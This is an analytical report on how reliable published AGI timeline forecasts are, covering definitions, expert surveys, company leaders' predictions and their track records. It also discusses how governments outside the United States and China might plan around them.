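# How reliable AGI timeline forecasts are, and how countries outside the United States and China should use them in planning

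## What an AGI forecast says and why planners elsewhere care

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all economically useful mental work at least as well as people do. Company leaders, academics, forecasting websites and modellers publish forecasts of when it will arrive, usually called timelines, and their dates differ by decades. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of researchers, whose pooled answers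 put the 50% year at 2047 on one wording of the question and at 2116 on another.

Governments have to act within that range of dates. A power station that a ministry approves today will probably still be running in the 2050s. Computer chips become outdated within a few years, so a state that buys a large data centre a decade too early wastes most of the money. A child who starts school at six in 2027 will leave at eighteen in 2039, after the Metaculus date and before either survey date. Security agencies have the least time to prepare, because an attacker could use a capable AI system as soon as they have one.

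The problem is sharper for countries that do not build the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) singles out the United States and China among the leading AI powers, and this report calls those two the "leading countries". Officials in Washington and Beijing can speed up or slow down AI development in their own countries, so for them a timeline is partly a statement about their own decisions. Officials in Ottawa or Delhi have to plan around a timeline they can do little to change. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the two leaders in every part of AI, and that depending on American or Chinese systems would expose their economies and politics to decisions made elsewhere. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave a bleaker view in an interview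 with Reed (2026), saying that by default most of these countries get all of the risk and almost none of the benefit. His claim is an argument about bargaining power, not a measurement, but it explains why AGI timelines matter to governments that have no say in them.

Countries outside the United States and China are in different positions. Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* describes Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as trying to keep both influence and access to frontier AI, and Europe as lacking leading frontier companies of its own. Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* also distinguishes the middle powers, which have functioning economies and bureaucracies into which they can fit AI, from the least developed countries, which often do not.

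### Four thresholds under one name

Much of the spread in dates comes from people forecasting different things. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is loose enough that people disagree about whether it has already been met. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported in January 2026 that the commentator Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met it, though she and many others disagreed. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a less demanding definition for European planning, under which AGI means systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition doesn't require high autonomy and excludes physical labour. The think tank considers AGI in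 this sense plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, is a much stricter standard. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which covers every task rather than most and adds a condition on price. Respondents had to judge feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine that nobody bought would still count. An older survey used the same label for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, at one point attaches this easier definition to the 2023 survey, whose respondents had read the stricter one. Officials writing a ministry's briefing note are likely to make the same mistake.

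The survey also asked about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. On paper this is nearly the same event as HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, but its pooled 50% year is 2116, about seventy years after the 2047 given for HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and cannot fully explain it. Respondents to the second question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured robots, or forecast adoption despite the instructions not to. Planners should not treat 2047 and 2116 as dates for two separate events, because they look more like two answers to roughly the same question. The size of the gap also suggests that respondents did not hold either answer firmly.

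The fourth threshold is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It sets a higher standard for quality of work than "most economically valuable work" does. It is not clearly stricter than the survey's HLMI, though people often describe it as the strictest threshold. A system that outclassed every lawyer and physicist but could not wire a new house would satisfy TED-AI and fail HLMI. Because the thresholds are not in a clear order of difficulty, no fixed number of years converts a date for one into a date for another.

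### One forecaster, several dates

The same forecaster will give different dates for different AGI thresholds. Cotra writes in another issue of Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra, for example, uses three milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when it can just barely keep the sector going without humans. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would hurt the sector more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess.

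Ryan Greenblatt uses a similar idea of parity in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Greenblatt applies it first to AI research, then to everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, including mining, manufacturing and logistics. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project separates TED-AI from the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's January 2026 date for TED-AI comes from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives each person's median year, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

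| Forecaster, early 2026 | Earlier milestone | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research: early 2031 | Parity in the AI industry and war: late 2034 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research: early 2030 | Parity in AI production: mid-2032 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder: early 2032 | TED-AI: January 2035 |

Seen from March 2026, Greenblatt's first milestone is about five years away and the second nearly nine. A newspaper could call either one "AGI". The choice of definition also changes policy advice. In war games from 2024 that Sarma and colleagues recount, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

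### In the laboratory, in use, in the economy

AGI forecasts are confusing partly because they use different thresholds and partly because they describe different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then businesses and public bodies build it into products and routines. Only later does it measurably change productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

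Suppose a Californian laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that does accountancy, translation and most other desk work as well as the people who now do it. The researcher's forecast is then correct. But the company spends a year on safety tests and sells to large American customers first. In Portugal, for example, the law still requires a licensed auditor to sign company accounts. Small firms keep half their records on paper, banks take years to rewrite their procedures, and employers let staff retire instead of dismissing them. Portuguese employment figures show nothing unusual until the mid-2040s, so the economist is also right.

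Fifteen years would be quick compared with the spread of electricity in American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite that record but caution against relying on it, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Recent evidence still supports treating the stages separately. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test built from real job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Part of that gap may exist because the test does not capture the whole of a job, rather than because adoption is slow.

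Countries other than the United States and China face an extra wait between the first stage and the second, because a foreign company or government may decide when they get access. Within a country, a cyber-defence agency and an employment ministry need forecasts of different stages, so a single "AGI date" helps neither of them. The agency has to watch what exists in laboratories anywhere, and dangerous abilities may appear well before AGI by any definition. The ministry can usually wait for signs in its own labour market.

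### Reading the probabilities

A useful forecast gives, for every future date, the chance that the event will have happened by then. Plotted over time, these chances form a curve that never falls, and the median is the date when it reaches 50%. For HLMI, the pooled 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027, a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 25% chance of HLMI within about a decade of the survey. Which point on the curve matters to a planner depends on how much harm preparing too late would do. A security agency has good reason to care about the 10% year, just as engineers build dykes to withstand floods larger than the median.

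A forecast also shows how likely a long wait is. In the AI Futures Project's summer forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these figures from the 70% and nearly 90% given by the group's model, which seemed too confident. His forecast leaves a 20% chance that the milestone comes later or never.

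Forecasts also need a date of issue, because they can change within weeks. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI, an easier target than most definitions of AGI, was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. By 26 July, the median was 3 September 2027, more than nine months earlier but still well inside that range.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can be a poor estimate of the median time between them. Suppose a first milestone takes 1, 2 or 20 years, each equally likely, and a second takes a further 1, 2 or 20 years, with the same odds. The median wait for each step is 2 years. Adding the steps gives nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 40. The median total is 21 years, so subtracting the medians suggests 19 years between the milestones, when the median gap is 2. Real forecasts also have a long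 tail of slow outcomes, and the tails add up when one delay follows another. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. Part of the difference is that the shorter figure covers only futures in which the first milestone comes before 2035, and Greenblatt expects the second to follow faster when the first comes early. By these estimates, a government that plans to use the first milestone as its warning would have about half the time that the two medians suggest.

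Then there are conditional forecasts, which hold only if something else is true. The commonest gives a date *if AGI arrives at all*. To get the plain probability one multiplies:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI ever) × P(AGI by year *t*, if ever)

If a forecaster thinks AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a median arrival date of 2035 if it does, then the overall chance of AGI by 2035 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in a later year, when the chance that AGI has arrived, assuming it ever does, is 62.5%.

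The forecasts have other conditions that are easy to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Greenblatt mostly leaves out aggressive government action to slow AI. The AI Futures Project decided in summer 2026 that all its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", after finding that its members had been making different assumptions about this. Its older and newer dates are therefore not strictly comparable. Nearly all these assumptions make the dates earlier, so a planner who thinks a war or a moratorium is likely should move them later.

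### Why nobody can score an AGI forecast yet

Forecasters are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions. Weather forecasters get a new one every day, but AGI arrives once or not at all, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. If 2027 passes without HLMI, that won't refute a forecast that gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, because the same forecast gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't. Even if AGI does arrive, each forecaster will have only one result, which isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

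Some people might not even notice AGI's arrival. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software kept the model's reasoning between steps. The organisation that runs the puzzles had already warned that a full score would not prove AGI. Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's statement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) traces how the term has moved away from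 its earlier technical use.

Forecasting websites avoid this dispute by writing down in advance what will count as AGI. This lets them score the forecasts, but it also narrows what is being forecast. 80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes general robotic skills, and too lax because it leaves out long independent projects and new scientific ideas. An AI could meet every condition in the definition and still be unable to do most jobs that people do from home.

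## Public predictions by researchers and company leaders

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have already passed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The 95 predictions came in many forms, and Armstrong turned each into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and, for a statement of probabilities, the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for a partial AI, he used that date unchanged. These rules can exaggerate disagreement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-edit of the collection, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects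 it "within about 100 years". They probably mean nearly the same thing, but the midpoint rule puts their predictions fifty years apart.

The predictors disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. They most often expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 fell in that range (34%), as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away suits the person who gives it, because it makes their work sound relevant and will probably not arrive during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the speaker's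 expected death.

### A misread column

The paper's most quotable conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. The published data had no column for expertise, but it had one for how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. This label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had the label, which matches the number of experts given in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was a mistake.

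Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the speakers did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists expect AI sooner than other AI researchers do. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2030 for futurists (6 predictions), 2033 for AGI researchers (13) and 2051 for other AI researchers (16). These samples are tiny. AGI researchers may give earlier dates than other AI researchers because they know more about the problem, or because people who already believe AGI is near choose to work on it. Neither version of the analysis can show which group is more accurate, because both compare predicted dates for an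 event that had not happened.

After the correction, predictions still cluster around twenty years ahead, although less strongly outside the AGI researchers and futurists. If predictors were converging on a real date, later predictions should look less far ahead. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, which suggests that predictors were not converging. But people made most of the predictions within a twenty-year period, which is too short for a good test.

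The collection also has problems that re-sorting can't fix. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, and entries collected in a biased way, then added a few missing predictions, which left 65. More seriously, everyone in the collection had chosen to speak in public. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later on average, though individual comparisons ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. The same difference appears in the field's early decades. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares six optimistic public statements from that period with Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers, who were more cautious. An official who reads only the predictions people volunteer to newspapers and podcasts will therefore tend to see dates that are too early to represent the field.

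None of this shows whether today's predictions are right. Company leaders now mostly predict AGI within a few years, so the old joke that AI is always two decades away doesn't describe their predictions. The shorter deadlines also make these predictions easier to check.

### The leaders' record

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has one of the longest records of public AGI predictions. In a written interview in 2011, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050 of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis said in March 2025 that AGI, meaning a system with all the complicated capabilities that people have, was five to ten years away. Their forecasts were some years apart even though both had access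 to the same unreleased systems.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, set a higher threshold and a much nearer date. In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". When the two years ended in April 2026, even forecasters known for short timelines still thought AI that matched top experts was years away.

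Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" or much later cannot be proved wrong, because it sets no latest date. Anthropic has since given a firmer date, early 2027, for what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports a different claim from the company's updated share-sale prospectus of November 2026, that it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic bases that claim on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models, rather than on its current models.

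OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Sam Altman said on a livestream in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). Both companies now talk less about when AI will match people at most work and more about when it will do AI research, a narrower target that they can measure internally.

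| Speaker and date | What was to happen | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 and 2023 | AI roughly as good as humans at science and engineering | 50% by 2028 | Not yet due |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | By April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest, or much later | Cannot fail |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI with all human capabilities | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
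| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Missed; true of Anthropic's own code a year later |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The table has too few predictions to calculate anyone's success rate. Longer lists can mislead. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* records 44 failed predictions by 30 people, and 21 of the predictions date from 2016 to 2025. It leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often these people are wrong.

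### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. When The Information revisited the prediction after six months had passed, it took him to mean all code everywhere, as most listeners would have.

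The narrower reading can be checked against Anthropic's own figures. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code around February 2025. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production software, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the prospectus puts Claude's share at more than 90% of code contributions for September 2026. If these figures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, whereas Amodei had allowed at most six.

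So the prediction was eight to twelve months late even at Anthropic, which was best placed to fulfil it because its staff build the model and can use it before anyone else. If Anthropic had not reached 90% by the following May, the rest of the world very probably had not reached it by September 2025. The prediction failed as a forecast about all code, but it was still informative about direction, since Amodei was closer to the truth than a sceptic who expected AI's share at Anthropic to level off below half.

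The meaning of the 90% figure is less clear. Montoro notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or say how much AI-written code goes into use without human changes. The prospectus also says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, all by hand. At 45 times that volume, the daily total is 4,500 lines. If the engineer still types 100 of them, AI's share is almost 98%. AI's share could therefore exceed 90% even if people write as much code as before.

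This matters to an employment ministry in a country like Poland or India, where many people write software for foreign clients. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, so it would be a mistake to conclude from "AI writes 90% of the code" that nine programmers in ten have nothing to do. Whether a software firm in Bangalore needs fewer programmers depends on how much more software its clients want, which Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure.

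### The research intern

OpenAI's goals are a better test in one respect, because Altman gave target months for them. When he announced them, he also warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", but other people tend to leave that out when they repeat the dates. Goals also differ from forecasts, because a company can move staff and computing power towards a goal and will usually announce one that it expects to reach.

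On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that, "according to our measurements", the company now had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. It also pointed out that the qualifiers limit the claim considerably, because somebody else has to define the task and a person has to direct the system.

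The published numbers fit the definition, but only because the definition is modest. The agents resemble an intern who is quick and very useful at some things but needs supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents were completing an estimated 35% of tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of two to four hours, the figure was 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

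OpenAI also reported in the September announcement that its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands over to agents, and does not mean that each agent-day replaces a researcher's day. Agents may spend hours on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures do, and its people still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

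An intern that works at OpenAI may not be available elsewhere. The company's agents work on its own code and computers, and for people who know how to use them. In mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that comes to more than $150,000 a year, which is more than most European universities pay a researcher. The heaviest users used far more, up to $23,000 a day by November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A laboratory in Lisbon or Nairobi might be unable to afford the intern even if it had access to a similar model.

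Several research groups with no ties to OpenAI could test the intern independently. Each group would write some tasks that take a few days and give them to the system with a fixed budget. Other specialists would then judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. This would show whether the intern is useful outside OpenAI, whereas the company's own measurements only show whether it is useful internally.

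The March 2028 goal will be harder to judge, because people already describe it in different ways. Bellan wrote of a "fully automated" researcher. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean AI that handles entire research projects on its own. OpenAI's September announcement describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", which could mean that a person reads the finished paper or corrects the work every day. OpenAI could therefore announce success in 2028 under a looser definition while AI that meets a stricter one is still years away. Governments that intend to react to the announcement would benefit from deciding now which definition matters to them.

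### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

People who take the leaders seriously usually point out that they see systems the public does not. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. A leader who has tried a model due for release in six months knows something about the coming year, but much less about 2032, because that depends on models nobody has built.

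Anthropic warns in its updated prospectus that the data it uses to judge the pace of its own progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened. A foreign government that relies on the company's statements would learn of the acceleration even later.

The case for distrusting these predictions is also strong. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was preparing in November 2026 to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who thinks this is decades away has little reason to buy shares at that price. Altman also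 announced his research goals on the day OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

But commercial interest doesn't explain everything the companies say. Anthropic's "imminently" appears beside a warning that faster progress could be a considerable safety risk, though companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down the danger so that Anthropic can sound like a normal company. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend in September. A slowdown would cost OpenAI money. Dismissing warnings about a product's power as advertisements for it would make any statement count as hype, and the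 accusation would then be uninformative.

Much of the leaders' optimism is probably due to self-selection, since people who doubt that AGI is near seldom found companies to build it. In the old predictions, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers long before any of them had shares worth billions to sell, and people who volunteered predictions gave earlier dates than people who answered surveys. Leaders can be sincere and still be an unrepresentative sample. For the same reason, agreement among them is weak evidence. They also read the same results, hire from one another and compete for the same investors, so their forecasts are not independent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

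### Using a leader's prediction

Officials outside the leading countries use these statements, and the European Commission has relied on them. When a new prediction appears, it is most useful to record that day its exact words, whose work it covers, its deadline and who will judge the outcome. Nobody could have completed this record for Amodei's prediction about code, because it was unclear whose code he meant. A call to Anthropic in March 2025 might have settled the question, but by September 2025 the company had an obvious interest in giving the narrower answer.

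Predictions about the coming year deserve more weight than dates for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between *grind*, progress that comes from more work and money, and *insight*, progress that needs a new idea. Project managers estimate grind fairly well because they have run similar projects before. The intern goal was set eleven months before its deadline and depended largely on improving and deploying existing tools. AI that can do most human work may also require insights, and a leader's confidence doesn't show that it won't.

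A planning unit in Warsaw that reads about OpenAI's March 2028 goal learns that one of the world's best-funded companies intends to automate much of its own research within about fifteen months and is spending heavily to do so. If the company succeeds, later systems may arrive faster than past trends suggest. This justifies scheduling a review for spring 2028 and asking the cyber-defence agency what it would do if capabilities improved sharply that year. The goal is a poor reason to redesign Poland's vocational schools, because OpenAI has not predicted when a Polish employer could buy such a system or what it would cost.

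## Surveys and standing panels of experts

People who volunteer predictions tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys, so a survey that invites a whole field should be less skewed than a collection of interviews. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people based on their recent publications at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have ever thought about AGI.

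For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066. They offered $50 for a completed survey, after a trial in which payment led to many more replies. Of the researchers with a working address, 2,778 (15%) took part.

The 85% who didn't reply might have given different answers. Grace explains in *FAQ* (2025), a defence of the survey's methods, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would not be especially keen to reply. The team also looked up some of the people who didn't reply. Women had replied about two-thirds as often as the average invitee, and people who took their first degree in Asia 84% as often. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a fuller response from them would have made the pooled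 date slightly earlier. But the team could only check facts such as gender and education, not the opinions of people who didn't reply.

The regional difference should also worry governments that consult only their own researchers. A ministry in Seoul might well hear earlier dates for AGI than one in Berlin, even if both groups had read the same papers.

### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two forms of its timing question. Half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Anyone with a settled view should describe the same probability curve in either form.

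In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 answers. The table shows the median answer to each form.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked to name a date gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, while those asked to name a probability gave it 30% over the same period. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question produces more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally.

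The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three replies, giving a chance of HLMI by every future year. It then averages the curves year by year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047. This date may not match any expert's own answer, although it is often called the median expert's date, and a confident minority can shift it considerably. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The average is 34%, although two of the three think it unlikely, and the median is 10%. Adamczewski uses medians instead of averages, but with very low confidence that this is an improvement.

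The choice of curve matters less. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always fit all three of a respondent's answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted everyone's answers with more flexible curves, and the pooled result hardly changed.

### From 2061 to 2047

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
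|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

In these surveys, the 50% date for HLMI went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, so it came 21 years closer in seven years. In older public predictions, by contrast, human-level AI stayed about equally far away as the years passed. An earlier survey loosely fits the newer pattern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would do most professions as well as a typical human, and reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 survey, of a different group of experts, gave a similar 50% date for HLMI, which is a much harder target.

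Nearly all the change in researchers' HLMI forecasts between 2016 and 2023 happened in the last fourteen months, around the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers may have learned a great deal from it, or they may have been caught up in the general excitement. Their forecasts for narrower tasks are a partial check on which it was. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. The expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, compared with thirteen years for HLMI, and the dates for eleven tasks moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier, but researchers still seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than about the individual tasks.

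No newer date has replaced 2047. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in May 2026.

### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour, here 2047 and 2116, exceeded sixty years in all three rounds. Differences between the respondents can't easily explain it, because AI Impacts chose at random who would get which question. AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, so one profession, surveyed in a single month, expected human-level AI in 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question.

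As part of the questions about full automation, respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The largest group of answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" work, which includes their own field, AI research. OpenAI hopes to automate AI research by 2028, so either the company or many of these researchers have badly misjudged how hard it is to automate.

Adamczewski treats the two wordings as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date falls between two conflicting answers, and few researchers would recognise it as their own. Adamczewski's figures for the spread of opinion are more useful. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered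 near zero and near certainty. Yet when the survey team asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% answered "not much".

Most researchers probably estimate a date for AGI only when asked in a survey that takes about 15 minutes, so a ten-year difference between two surveys may have nothing to do with developments in AI.

The survey's 10% dates depend less on the wording of the question than its 50% dates do. The two wordings give 10% dates only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, but 50% dates 69 years apart. A cyber-defence agency that plans for early cases can get some use out of either 10% date. A pensions ministry that wants a central date can't use the 50% dates in the same way, and it should know that it will probably see the earlier one first. Adamczewski checked twenty works that cite the survey and found that seven quoted either result, and six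 of those gave only the earlier date, the one for HLMI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, tries to fix some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. It launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run monthly surveys, or "waves", for three years. The surveys have been a little less frequent than planned, and the eighth wave began in April 2026.

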